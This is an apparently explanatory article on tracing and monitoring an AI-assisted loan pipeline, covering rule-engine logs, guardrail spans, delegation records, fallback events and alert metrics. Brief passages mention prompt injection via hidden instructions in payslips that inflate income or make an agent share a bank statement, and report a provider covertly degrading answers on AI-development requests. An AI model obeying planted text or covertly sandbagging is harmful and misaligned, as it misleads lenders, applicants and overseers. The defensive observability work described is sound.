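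Token counts also can't show whether the answer is right. If the backup model had extracted €3,200 instead of €2,300, its answer would have had the same number of digits and probably the same 180 tokens. The cost and finish reason would also have been the same. The conventions define a record for quality scores, with labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", which tracing software can attach to a call. But Wang points out that OpenTelemetry only carries the score and does not calculate it. A person or another program would have to read the payslip again before this call's span could be labelled "incorrect".

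## How are the two kinds of record joined into one trace?

The lender now has an entry for R-114 in OPA's log and a span for the call to the backup model. Joining them requires every component to use the same trace identifier and each span to point to the right parent. Tracing libraries do part of this, but the lender's programmers have to do the rest, because no library can detect where a loan decision begins and ends.

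### Building the trace step by step

The program that receives the application starts by opening the root span, and the tracing software generates the trace identifier. The root span should carry the application number as an attribute, because an applicant who complains will quote that number and won't know the trace identifier.

The program then sends OPA a request to check the eligibility rules. The request includes the `traceparent` header, and OPA copies the trace identifier into its log entry. Drools often runs inside the calling program, so there is no web request to carry a header. In that case, the listener that records the fired rules can read the current span's identifiers from memory and write them into each entry.

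The lender's client software opens a span before it sends the payslip to the model and closes it when the answer arrives. If an outside company runs the model, that company normally keeps its own spans. A slow call then appears as one long span, and the lender cannot tell whether the model was slow or the request was waiting for a free machine.

Each version belongs on the span of the step that used it. If the lender copied the rule version from a configuration file onto the root span, it could be wrong just after a rule change. The bundle revision in OPA's entry and the model version in the provider's reply are more reliable. The lender has to add the versions of the prompt and the pipeline's code itself, because nobody else will supply them.

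A span link can record that R-114 used the model's figure. Datadog, a monitoring company, recommends links when one span's output feeds another span's input. To create the link, the program that calls OPA needs the span identifier of the model call that produced the €2,300, so the code that extracts the figure should pass that identifier along with it.

The human review happens the next day. It is safer for the lender to end the automated trace on time and save its identifiers in the case file than to keep the root span open until the review. Tracing software normally sends a span to storage only when it ends, so a restart during the night would lose an open root span. Nobody can add to a span once it has ended. When the reviewer opens the case, the case-management system starts a new trace with a link to the old one.

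New Relic, another monitoring company, says its product shows linked traces only if both are in the sample. If the lender kept 10% of its traces and chose them independently, it would have both traces for only 1% of the reviewed applications. It should instead decide once for each application whether to keep both.

### The complete trace of the loan application

The tree below shows the whole decision and the queue that holds the income check until a second program is free to run it.

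```
Trace 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c
17 November 2026 (UTC)

loan_decision                        10:41:25–10:42:04
│     application: LN-20418
│     pipeline release: 4.7.1
├─ OPA lending/eligible              10:41:26
│     R-101: true
│     rules: lending 2026-11-03.2
├─ read payslip                      10:41:28–10:42:04
│  ├─ chat reader-a                  10:41:28–10:41:58
│  │     error: timeout
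│  │     model version: not reported
│  │     tokens: not reported
│  └─ chat reader-b                  10:41:58–10:42:03
│        model version: reader-b-2026-09-14
│        prompt version: payslip-12
│        tokens: 6,200 in, 180 out
│        answer: stored separately
└─ queue income check                10:42:04
   └─ process income check           10:42:07–10:42:08
      │  link: chat reader-b (source of payslip_income)
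      ├─ OPA lending/review          10:42:07
      │     R-114: true
      │     rules: lending 2026-11-03.2
      └─ open review case            10:42:08

Trace c3d41f7e92ab4b06a85e17f0d2964c8b
18 November 2026 (UTC)

human_review                         09:15:20–09:21:05
      link: process income check (trace 0af76519...)
      outcome: declined
```

An investigator can start with the refusal at the bottom, follow the link to the income check, and find R-114 below it. The other link leads from the income check to the backup model's call and its stored answer. Without that link, the investigator would have to guess that the payslip figure came from reader-b, the only model in the trace whose call succeeded. That guess would be right here, but the same method would not work for an applicant with three payslips.

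The link is on the lender's own span for the income check because OPA creates its own span, and the lender's program can't add anything to it. The root span ends at 10:42:04, before R-114 fires, because the first program finishes once the check is in the queue. A chart of root span durations would therefore show 39 seconds for a process that took 43.

### Where the join breaks

The queue is the most likely place for this trace to break. Tracing libraries usually add `traceparent` to web requests automatically, but a queue delivers only what the sender puts into the message. New Relic advises developers to put the trace context in the message headers and to check that it is valid before creating a link from it. It also recommends marking the sending span as a "producer" and the receiving span as a "consumer". If the lender's code left out the header, R-114 would end up in a separate trace,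 with both incomes but no application number. The lender can detect this by searching for consumer spans with no parent or link.

Batch jobs have a similar problem, because a scheduler starts a program directly and sends it no web request. The scheduler can pass the context in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. In 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking users to help stabilise this method. It also suits only jobs that belong to a single trace. If a nightly job checked 500 applications, one variable could not hold 500 contexts, so the lender would have to store a context with each application. The job should then have 500 links, and any shortfall would be the number of applications that had lost their connection.

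Some components start a new trace even when they receive a valid header. Tracing agents from Elastic, a search and monitoring company, continue the incoming trace by default, but an operator can set them to start a new one always or only when the caller does not use an Elastic agent. If one of the lender's teams used Elastic with that last setting and another used OpenTelemetry, every call from the OpenTelemetry team to the Elastic team would break the trace. Elastic also warns that two sets of tracing software in the same program can compete for the context.

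Listing all root spans by name would expose most of these breaks. In this pipeline, only `loan_decision` and `human_review` should be roots. If `process income check` appears on the list, its context was missing or ignored.

A missing span can have other causes. If a span's parent identifier points to a span that is not in storage, the context arrived but the parent span was lost or has not ended yet. A span can also be missing because it was merged into its parent. According to LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1*, LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards model calls to different providers, has done this by default with the model call's span since version 1.81.0 to save storage. A query for the separate span then finds nothing, although the parent has the model's details.

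Clock differences don't break the links, but they can make a correct trace look wrong. Suppose that the clock on OPA's server is six seconds slow. R-114 would appear to fire at 10:42:01, two seconds before the backup model finished its answer, and an investigator might conclude that the rule had used some other figure. The lender can detect the error and measure it, because OPA cannot receive a request before the program sends it or answer after the program has the reply:

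```
lender's record of the call:   10:42:07.000 to 10:42:07.040
OPA's record of the same call: 10:42:01.010 to 10:42:01.030

OPA's clock is slow by at least 5.990 s (start times)
                   and at most 6.010 s (end times)
```

Google used the same reasoning in Dapper to set limits on the times that servers reported. A lender can look for clock errors by searching for spans that start before their parents, though this check may miss a clock that is slow by only a few milliseconds. When the links and the times give different orders for the steps, the links are usually more reliable.

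None of these searches finds an application that left no spans. To find one, the lender has to compare its traces with a list from outside the tracing system. For example, if the case-management system has 1,000 decisions for one day and storage has 993 `loan_decision` roots, seven decisions have no trace, and the lender can identify them by comparing application numbers.

### NeMo Guardrails, a library with two ways of tracing

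NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library from NVIDIA that puts checks, called rails, around a language model. An input rail examines a request before the model receives it, and an output rail examines the model's answer. The lender could use an input rail to block payslips that contain hidden instructions to report a higher income.

Such a check may be a fixed rule or may call a model of its own, so the library has to join both kinds of record even within one check. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* gives this hierarchy for its default engine:

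```
guardrails.request              one per request
└─ guardrails.rail              one per rail that ran
   └─ guardrails.action         one per action of the rail
      └─ {operation} {model}    one per model call
```

The rail's span records the rail's name, its type, and whether it stopped the request. The action below it is the code that did the checking. If that code called a model, the model's span has the usual names and token counts. An investigator can see that a rail blocked a payslip and which model's answer the rail relied on.

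The library has two engines that produce these spans in different ways. LLMRails, the default, writes an internal log during the request and rebuilds the spans from it afterwards. NVIDIA's function for creating them takes a base time and a parent context, which place each span in the tree. IORails, an experimental engine that users must turn on, creates the spans as it runs. In its tree, the main call to the model is directly below the request, and only calls made by rails are below actions.

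If the program crashed after the input rail had passed the payslip, while the main model was still writing, LLMRails would leave nothing in the trace because it would not yet have created any spans for the request. With IORails, the input rail's spans would have ended and might already be in storage, but NVIDIA's sample setup sends finished spans in batches, so a crash could still destroy the latest ones. The spans for the request and the main model call would be lost because they had not ended. If the input rail's spans survived, the rail's parent span would be missing, but an investigator could still see which rail had run.

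The trace contains more information when an error doesn't crash the program. IORails marks every span that the error passes through as failed and records the error in each one.

The engines also differ in what they record:

| | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | not recorded | recorded if the provider reports them |
| Simple parameters of an action | one attribute each | not recorded |
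| Calls to services other than language models | no separate span | separate span |
| Answers from the library's own cache | marked | no such cache |
| Metrics | not supported | supported |

Action parameters could be a privacy problem. Both engines leave out prompts and answers unless the user opts in, and Pouyanpi (2025) listed protecting such data as a goal of the code change that reworked the library's tracing. But NVIDIA mentions no such condition for action parameters. If the lender passed an applicant's income to an action, LLMRails might write it into the trace even though the prompt was left out.

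LLMRails always fills in the field for the model that answered, while IORails fills it in only if the provider returned a name. A value in that field is therefore weaker evidence of which model version read the payslip when it comes from LLMRails.

By default, an IORails trace shows which rail blocked a request but not why. The reason appears only if the lender has turned on the capture of prompts and answers. To keep the explanation without storing private text, the lender would have to record a short reason code itself.

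Some setups produce no spans. The library relies on the application to set up OpenTelemetry and silently discards every span if this hasn't been done. IORails also has two versions of its function for running checks without a main model call, and the synchronous one, which makes the program wait for the result, runs with tracing turned off. A developer who switched to it would remove the checks from the trace without seeing an error. The lender should send a test request that a rail must block, then look for that block in its trace storage.

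Ordinary logs can fill part of the gap. With the setup in NVIDIA's *Exporting Guardrails Logs to OpenTelemetry*, OpenTelemetry automatically attaches the trace context to most of the library's log entries, though the detailed "verbose" mode needs an extra step. The library writes log entries during the request, so some could survive a crash that left LLMRails without spans. Those entries would carry the identifiers of whichever span the lender's own program had open at the time.

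### How should a trace record a rule's verdict?

A trace also needs a place for the result of each check. NeMo Guardrails uses its own field, `rail.stop`, while *GUARDRAIL Spans* (2026), a guide for the tracing product Phoenix, describes a dedicated type of span. The guide requires only the type, so a valid span can lack the result. A lender that used both products would need two queries to count its blocked requests. Developers have proposed several common formats to OpenTelemetry, but these differ on whether the result should be a span, an attribute or an event.

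Pull request 3233, a proposed change to OpenTelemetry's conventions, would give each check its own span, named `apply_guardrail`. Microsoft has already shipped a version of this in its tracing library. In that version, a check's span should be a child of the operation the check protects, and consecutive checks each get their own span. The span records findings as events and omits the checked text unless the developer adds it.

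Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* lists fields for the policy's identifier, name and version, a code and a readable reason for the decision, and the version of the checking software. The lender could record R-114 and its bundle revision in these fields, but only the decision and the type of target are required. Another field holds a hash of the input, a short fingerprint computed from the text, which an investigator could use to confirm that a stored payslip is the one the check examined. If the input were only an income figure, the hash would not hide it, since anyone could hash every plausible income and look for a match.

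Microsoft's design could mislead investigators because the developer has to give a decision when the span starts, though they can change it later. Microsoft's example starts with "allow" and changes it to "deny" after the check finds hate speech. If an error stopped the check before that change, the span could reach storage marked "allow" even though the check had not reached a decision. Starting with a value such as "not yet decided" would be safer, if the software accepts one.

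The format also suits safety checks better than lending rules. R-114 fired four seconds after the model call ended and does not protect that call, so it has no obvious parent under Microsoft's rule. R-114 also sent the loan to a person instead of allowing or denying it.

Pull request 3336 would make a smaller change by adding an outcome attribute to OpenTelemetry's evaluation event, the existing record for quality scores. The main objection is that the attribute would overlap with the event's label, since OpenTelemetry's example values for the label include "pass" and "fail". But the examples also include "relevant" and "incorrect". A separate outcome field could let users count failures without knowing each evaluator's wording, if its values were fixed.

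Issue 3244, *Proposal* by the GitHub user slovingu8688-beep, describes an event that would record actions a system considered but did not take. Existing conventions cover what a model or tool did, but after an incident a company may need to prove that its software evaluated a step and deliberately held back. In the loan case, the event could show that the pipeline had considered automatic approval before it sent the application to a reviewer. The event would attach to an existing span and would not control anything. A later draft reduced the idea to optional attributes on the evaluation event, which record the chosen path and whether the software had evaluated alternatives, but not the reasons. The phrase "negative proof" in the issue's title is too strong, because the program that made the decision also writes the event, and a faulty program could report an evaluation that never took place.

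*OTEP* (May 2026), by the GitHub user eeee2345, describes the format closest to a rule engine's log. It has fields for the rule, the rule set and its version, the severity, and the action, which is "allow", "block", "warn" or "ask". "Ask" covers approval by a person, so it would suit R-114, although a severity level makes little sense for an income check. The action is required whenever a check ran, but the rule is required only if one matched. An entry with "allow" and no rule would therefore mean that the check ran and found nothing, which OPA's list of successful rules cannot record.

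The reviewers' objections were mostly about scope and neutrality. Some had already asked for the prefix `agent` instead of `gen_ai`, because certain security tools monitor agents without handling model calls. Another wanted all named products removed, so that no set of rules would appear favored. An automated review by GitHub's Copilot flagged a proposed correlation identifier because it duplicated information in the parent link. A maintainer then explained that the project does not generally use this type of document for naming conventions, and eeee2345 closed the proposal on 16 May, the day it opened. The discussion went back to issue 132 in the new repository for AI conventions.

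The older proposals, issue 3244 and pull requests 3233 and 3336, were all filed in the general repository. The AI conventions are no longer maintained there, so work on any of the three would now have to continue in the new repository. In January 2026, issue 3244 had no one assigned to it and was still waiting for a first assessment.

Meanwhile, the lender can store the rule, its version and the verdict under its own names and translate them later. It should mark R-114's span as failed only if the check crashes, not if it blocks an application. Otherwise, every application with mismatched incomes would raise the pipeline's error rate. A tracing component from the security company Mend treats blocked requests this way, because the check worked.

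### On whose authority did a step run?

The joined trace shows what happened and in what order, but not on whose behalf. This is rarely a problem for a fixed pipeline, because each trace belongs to one application, but it becomes a problem when people ask AI agents to do things for them. Suppose an underwriter asks an agent to verify an applicant's income while a fraud officer asks the same agent to investigate the employer. The agent reads the payslip, a bank statement and a company register, all under its own account. The trace may not show who authorised it to read the bank statement.

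Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call each such grant of authority a delegation and prove that ordinary traces are not always enough to tell two delegations apart. Their example has six actions in two traces. One delegation may have covered the first trace and another the second, or one could equally have covered all the actions in the file store and the other everything else. The records would be identical in both cases. There are 64 ways to divide six actions between two delegations, and a record that omits delegations is consistent with all of them.

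The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, namely that no recorded field reveals the delegation. If the underwriter and the fraud officer each had an agent with a separate account, the account name would reveal the delegation. The result applies to shared agents and to work that breaks up into many separate traces.

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway between the agents and their tools. It gives every action a delegation identifier and records the agent, the tool, the person who granted the authority, and a simple verb such as "read" or "share". If an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the new delegation refers to its parent, so a search can include both. An agent could supply a false identifier if ordinary trace attributes carried it, so the gateway issues the identifiers itself and ties them to a person who has logged in. If the delegation is unknown,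 the gateway records it as unknown instead of leaving the field empty.

To measure how badly the alternatives do, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Only 60–80% of the simulated actions had trace identifiers. This table gives the median share of a delegation's actions that each method recovered:

| Type of work | Trace identifiers only | Time windows | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
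| Parallel reads in several tools | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Several cooperating agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retries and changes of plan | 4% | 100% | 100% |

Trace identifiers failed when delegations were split into unconnected pieces. The median delegation had 35 pieces in the parallel work and 55 in the work with retries. The identifiers were enough for the cooperating agents, because each delegation happened to produce one connected trace.

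The other methods' scores of 100% are weak evidence that they grouped actions correctly, because the measure counts the actions that a method found but does not penalise it for including someone else's. A method that put a whole day's actions into one group would also score 100%. A second measure counts the different groupings that fit the records. For the combined method, the median was 1,543 for parallel reads and 107,718 for cooperating agents, so the records left many possible groupings.

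The paper's text and table disagree about the median number of groupings for cooperating agents. The text gives 10,856 for trace identifiers, but the table gives that number for time windows and 1 for trace identifiers. The table is more plausible, because trace identifiers should work well when each delegation has a single trace.

The gateway recovers every action that passes through it and leaves exactly one grouping, but Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this follows from the design. Their simulation therefore shows how the alternatives fail, but is weak evidence of how a gateway would perform in a real company, where some tools would bypass it. In a small test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Searches took about as long as before but were easier to write, with 1 to 3 steps instead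 of 6 to 14 by the researchers' count.

A delegation identifier also does not show that the person wanted the action. If hidden text in a payslip tricked the underwriter's agent into sharing a bank statement, the record would correctly place that action under the underwriter's delegation. The underwriter would need the rest of the trace to show where the instruction came from.

In the loan example, the delegation identifier would add little to the automated part. It would be more useful if the reviewer on 18 November had asked an agent to compare the payslip with the applicant's bank statements. Each of the agent's lookups might then have started its own trace, and the shared identifier would connect them all to the reviewer.

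## How should a fallback be recorded?

In the lender's trace, `read payslip` contains a call to reader-a that timed out and a call to reader-b that succeeded. An investigator can guess that reader-b replaced reader-a, because its call started just as reader-a's ended, but nothing in the trace confirms this. A pipeline that always calls two models and compares their answers could produce the same pattern, and many fallbacks leave even less evidence in the trace.

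### What takes over, and what triggers the switch

Several things can take over when the intended step fails:

| What takes over | In the loan pipeline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A retry | The pipeline sends the payslip to reader-a again | Delay, and perhaps a second charge |
| Another model | Reader-b reads the payslip | It may make different mistakes |
| Fixed rules | A program takes the first amount after the word "gross" | It fails on unfamiliar layouts |
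| A stored answer | The pipeline reuses the income from an earlier application | The income may have changed |
| A refusal | The pipeline tells the applicant that it cannot continue | The applicant gets no decision |
| A person | An employee types in the figure | It takes longer |

Recording what triggered a fallback is as important as recording the replacement. Time-outs and rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send) depend mostly on how busy a service is, so they affect whoever applies at that moment. Invalid output, low confidence and a guardrail's verdict depend on the document. If reader-a often fails on handwritten payslips, people with small employers will get the backup model more often than other applicants. The lender can notice this only if it recorded the trigger.

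A handover to a person is not always a fallback. R-114 sends applications with mismatched incomes to a reviewer by design, so the lender should record the handover as the rule's normal result. If both models had failed and an employee had read the payslip instead, that would have been a fallback.

### Why fallbacks hide

Suppose reader-a times out on 200 of 1,000 payslips and reader-b reads all 200. Every application goes through, so the pipeline's error rate is zero, even though a different model supplied a fifth of the incomes.

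Common monitoring tools also count a request as a success if the backup answers it successfully. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists only two values for a request's status in the log record, "success" and "failure". According to LiteLLM's *Prometheus metrics*, the gateway's counter of failed requests includes only those for which the client never received a successful response.

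Refusals are harder to see because they may not cause an error at any stage. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the caller receives HTTP status code 200 with "refusal" as the stop reason, and warns that monitoring based on error rates misses these refusals. In a batch job, a refused request even has the result type "succeeded".

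The same problem can distort tests of a model. *Fallbacks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a refused task typically scores zero, just like one the model attempted and failed. The institute's testing tool, Inspect, has an option that turns each refusal into an error. A lender that tests models on old payslips would need something similar.

### What existing fields reveal

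The most useful existing fields are the requested model and the model that answered. If they differ, a switch probably occurred. But comparing them only reveals a switch made within a single call. In the loan case, the lender's own code switched models by sending a new request, so the successful span has reader-b in both fields.

Gateways can also hide a switch to a backup model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires the exact name of the model the vendor used. But according to LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, the gateway often overwrites the model name in the response with the name the client requested. Tracing code that copies this name could record the intended model even when the backup answered.

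Other fields record only part of a fallback. NVIDIA lists `http.request.resend_count`, which counts how many times a web request was repeated, but a call to another model is a new request and does not increase the count. `error.type` records why reader-a failed but not what the pipeline did next, and a refusal with code 200 may leave it empty. `llm.cache.hit` shows that an answer came from storage, but most cache hits are routine, so it doesn't show whether the pipeline used the stored answer because a model had failed.

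Neither NVIDIA's list nor LiteLLM's standard log record has a field for a fallback. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not appear to define a fallback event, though the lender should check the new repository before inventing its own names. Inspect has the closest thing to a general format. It records the requested model, the model that answered, the number of requests the backup handled, and any details from the provider. However, the format was made for one provider's refusals and has no separate field for what triggered the fallback.

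### How LiteLLM records fallbacks

LiteLLM retries a failed call up to the limit its operator sets, then switches to another model. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* sorts these switches by trigger: a provider's content policy, a prompt that is too long for the model, and all other errors. Low confidence isn't an error, so the lender's own code would have to detect it and record the switch.

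The gateway spreads the evidence over four places:

| Record | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spend log | Number of fallbacks, requested model group, group that answered | The trigger |
| Response headers | Number of retries and fallbacks | The trigger, unless it was one of the gateway's own rate limits |
| Metrics | Requested model, backup model, class of error | The individual application |
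| Traces, version 2 | A span for each attempt, with the error and server address of each failure | A clear label for the fallback |

The spend log is the best place to start. If a request for model A ends up with model B, its row has B as `model_group`, A as `original_model_group`, and 1 as `attempted_fallbacks`. The gateway overwrites any values the calling program supplies for the last two fields, so a faulty program can't falsify them. Both fields are null in rows from before LiteLLM added them, which doesn't mean that no fallbacks occurred.

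LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v2* describes new traces that are off by default. In one example, a deployment (a particular copy of a model) fails four times before another answers. All five spans have the same name, "chat gpt-6.1-sol". A reader can see four errors and a success, but can't tell from the names alone whether the success was a fifth try on the same deployment or a fallback to another.

LiteLLM can also use a backup without counting it as a fallback. After a deployment fails repeatedly, LiteLLM stops sending it requests for a while, 30 seconds in one sample configuration. If the lender had set up reader-a and reader-b as the first and second choice within one group, the next few applications after reader-a's repeated failures would go straight to reader-b. Their traces would contain no failed call, and the spend log should show zero fallbacks because the response came from within the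 requested group.

A lender that relies on these records should test them. Since version 1.85.0, the gateway has ignored the flags that developers used to simulate a failure, so LiteLLM advises causing a real provider error outside production. The lender could do this and then check all four places for the resulting records.

### A minimal record

The program that makes the switch is in the best position to record it, because it has both the original plan and the reason for abandoning it. For the payslip, it could add this event to the `read payslip` span:

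```
{
  "event": "fallback",
  "time": "2026-11-17T10:41:58Z",
  "trigger": "timeout",
  "intended_path": "reader-a",
  "path_taken": "reader-b",
  "attempt": 2,
  "degraded": "unknown"
}
```

The trigger should come from a short fixed list, so the lender can count time-outs separately from refusals. If this payslip went straight to reader-b because of an earlier applicant's time-outs, the trigger should be "earlier failures" and the attempt number should be 1. Either path can be anything in the table at the start of this section, including a set of rules or a person.

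The attempt number counts every try, including the failed ones. In LiteLLM's example it would be 5. With that number, an investigator who found only three failed spans would know that one was missing.

The last field is the hardest to fill in. It should describe what the lender knows about the path, because nobody knew at 10:41:58 that €2,300 was wrong. The lender could run both models on a few hundred payslips with known incomes and set the field to "yes" if reader-b made clearly more mistakes. Here the lender had never compared the models, so the value should be "unknown".

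A backup can also be worse because it receives less information. When LiteLLM moves a conversation to another provider, it removes any encrypted reasoning from earlier turns that the new model can't decrypt, so the backup has to work out its answer without that reasoning.

A fallback can fail before any backup model is called. LiteLLM skips any backup that the caller has no permission to use or, in many cases, no budget for. If no other backup is left, the caller receives the first model's error. The lender should still write a fallback record, with "none" as the path taken, because otherwise the trace would look as if nobody had configured a backup.

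The record is most useful if the rest of the pipeline can use it. The program could add `"payslip_fallback": true` to the input it sends to OPA, so that R-114's log entry would include the fallback beside the two incomes. A rule could then require a second reading before anyone relied on the figure. The reviewer's screen could also show the fallback, which would have given the reviewer a reason to open the payslip. However, reviewers may start to ignore the notice if it appears on every case.

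### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

The lender can write this record only for switches it knows about. When a provider makes the switch, the lender depends on what the provider discloses.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for several sensitive subjects. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users each time this happened, and that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also flagged some harmless requests.

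People who use Claude's apps see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Companies that call the model from their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The same page explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files. Text in an uploaded payslip could therefore cause a refusal even if the lender's instructions were harmless.

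If the lender sets up a fallback, the response contains most of the minimal record. It names the model that answered, and a separate entry gives the model that declined, its replacement and the category of the refusal. A list of all attempts shows how many tokens each one used. The lender needs this list to check its bill, because the main token count covers only the model that answered and Anthropic charges for some refusals.

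The category was added later. In June, the entry described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed only the two models. UK AISI still writes that a successful fallback does not report the category. This contradicts Anthropic's current documentation and may describe the older format. The lender should store the whole entry because its tracing library may not yet recognise the newer fields.

Two details could still mislead an investigator. First, after a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those responses have no fallback entry because no model declined the requests. The lender can recognise them from the list of attempts, which includes the substitute but not the requested model. Second, if an answer arrives in pieces and the classifier stops it partway, the substitute continues from the text so far, so two models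 may have written one letter to an applicant. The fallback entry marks where the first model stopped.

At launch, one Claude Fable 5 safeguard gave the caller no sign that it had been triggered. If a request appeared to concern the development of advanced AI models, the model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). After researchers protested, the company apologised and reversed the policy within about a day.

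Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to release. The statement, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), also promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software would receive a reason for each refusal. The argument for secrecy has some force against people who try to evade a safeguard, but the secrecy also left honest customers unable to tell that the answer from the model they had requested was worse than usual. Comparing model names would not have revealed this, because no other model was involved.

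The visible fallbacks also caused problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers could not easily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered.

### Misrouted requests in 2025

An earlier fault at Anthropic involved no decision to switch. On 5 August 2025, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began to go to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts, and users received worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much larger. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these shares:

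| Group | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, at first | About 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Users of the programming tool Claude Code | About 30% had at least one misrouted message |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people when each person sends several. If a loan application needed ten model calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 7.7% of applications would include at least one misrouted call. In practice the calls were not independent. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so fewer people would be affected, but more severely.

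Users began to complain in early August, before Anthropic's own tests had found the fault, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August and produced different symptoms, which made the reports harder to interpret. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

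Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic later promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should catch this kind of fault sooner than pre-release tests.

A customer's trace would probably have shown nothing unusual, because the requested model had answered and there was no error, retry or refusal to record. The customer could still have recorded the provider's identifier for each response in OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.response.id` field. With those identifiers, a lender could ask the provider which payslips had gone to the wrong servers and read those again.

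## Which measurements show that a pipeline is going wrong?

The lender has to count events over many loan applications and compare the counts with their normal levels to notice that reader-a times out more often than it did last month, or that R-114 has stopped firing. The trace of a single application cannot show these changes. Most of these counts describe how the pipeline is operating. To find out whether its decisions are right, the lender needs later outcomes or a sample of cases that somebody has checked.

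### Measures of operation

The lender can calculate these measures from its traces and logs:

| Measure | Formula | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of a rule | times the rule fired ÷ times the engine evaluated it | Wrong threshold, changed input |
| Silent rules | active rules with no hit in the period ÷ all active rules | Broken condition, missing field |
| Disagreement rate | cases where rule and model differ ÷ cases where both gave an answer | Misreading, outdated rule |
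| Fallback rate | decisions with at least one fallback ÷ all decisions | Failing model or service |
| Referral rate | decisions sent to a person ÷ all decisions | Wrong threshold, broken check |
| Overturn rate | results a person changed ÷ results a person reviewed | Faulty rule or model |
| Tokens per completed decision | tokens of all calls, including failed ones ÷ completed decisions | Loops, longer prompts |
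| Cost per completed decision | cost of all calls, including failed ones ÷ completed decisions | Retries, lost caching |
| Time per step | end of the step − moment it could have started | Slow service, long queue |

A rule's hit rate depends on which cases the denominator includes. The denominator for R-114, for example, should leave out applicants whom an earlier rule has rejected. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, a study of outpatient care, describes a rule that checked drug orders against laboratory results and displayed an alert in 1,093 of 9,274 evaluations, or 11.8%. But the rule ran on only about half of all medication orders, so its hit rate per order would have been roughly 6%. Log settings can also distort the rate. If the lender drops OPA's entries for applications that passed R-114, only hits remain and the hit rate calculated from the log is 100%.

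A rule with no hits may be broken, or it may cover a case that rarely happens. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital rules that depend on how a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts and others stopped alerts from appearing. A hit count can reveal either kind of fault if the rule worked normally at first, but a rule that was wrong from the start has no normal count to compare with.

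A rule and a model can be compared only if both answer the same question. The lender could have a simple program extract the first amount after the word "gross" on every payslip, then compare it with the model's figure. In the loan case, the program would probably have found €3,200, and the mismatch would have exposed the misreading. If the two figures differ on 8% of payslips, at least one is wrong each time, so the error rates of the program and the model add up to at least 8%. Agreement is weaker evidence because both can make the same mistake.

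The overturn rate can be measured only where the system records a result that a person can change. R-114 sent the application to the reviewer without proposing a decision, so the reviewer could overturn only the model's figure of €2,300. The lender should therefore count how often reviewers correct a payslip figure. A high rate may point to a faulty rule or model. According to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, changes in policy, workflow or software can make hospital alerts malfunction, and staff then override them. But people can also override a correct alert, so *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) assessed whether overrides were appropriate as well as counting them. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may accept a wrong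 figure without checking it, as the reviewer did in the loan case.

Cost per completed decision should include the money spent on applications that never reached a decision. If 100 payslip readings cost $2.13 and 20 of those applications then fail, each of the 80 completed decisions costs 2.7 cents rather than 2.1.

The usual summaries of time per step can miss time-outs. Suppose a normal reading takes 5 seconds, but 2% of readings take 35 seconds because reader-a times out first. The median stays at 5 seconds and the average rises only to 5.6. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of readings finish, is also still 5 seconds, but the 99th percentile is 35 seconds.

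### How to set an alert limit

Suppose the lender makes 2,000 decisions a day, and 2% of them normally involve a fallback. That is 40 a day on average, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation (sigma) measures the usual size of this variation. If every decision has the same independent chance *p* of a fallback, the standard deviation for *n* decisions is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)). A common choice is to sound the alarm at three standard deviations above the average:

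```
expected count:      2,000 × 0.02           = 40
standard deviation:  √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 6.3
three-sigma limit:   40 + 3 × 6.26          = 58.8
```

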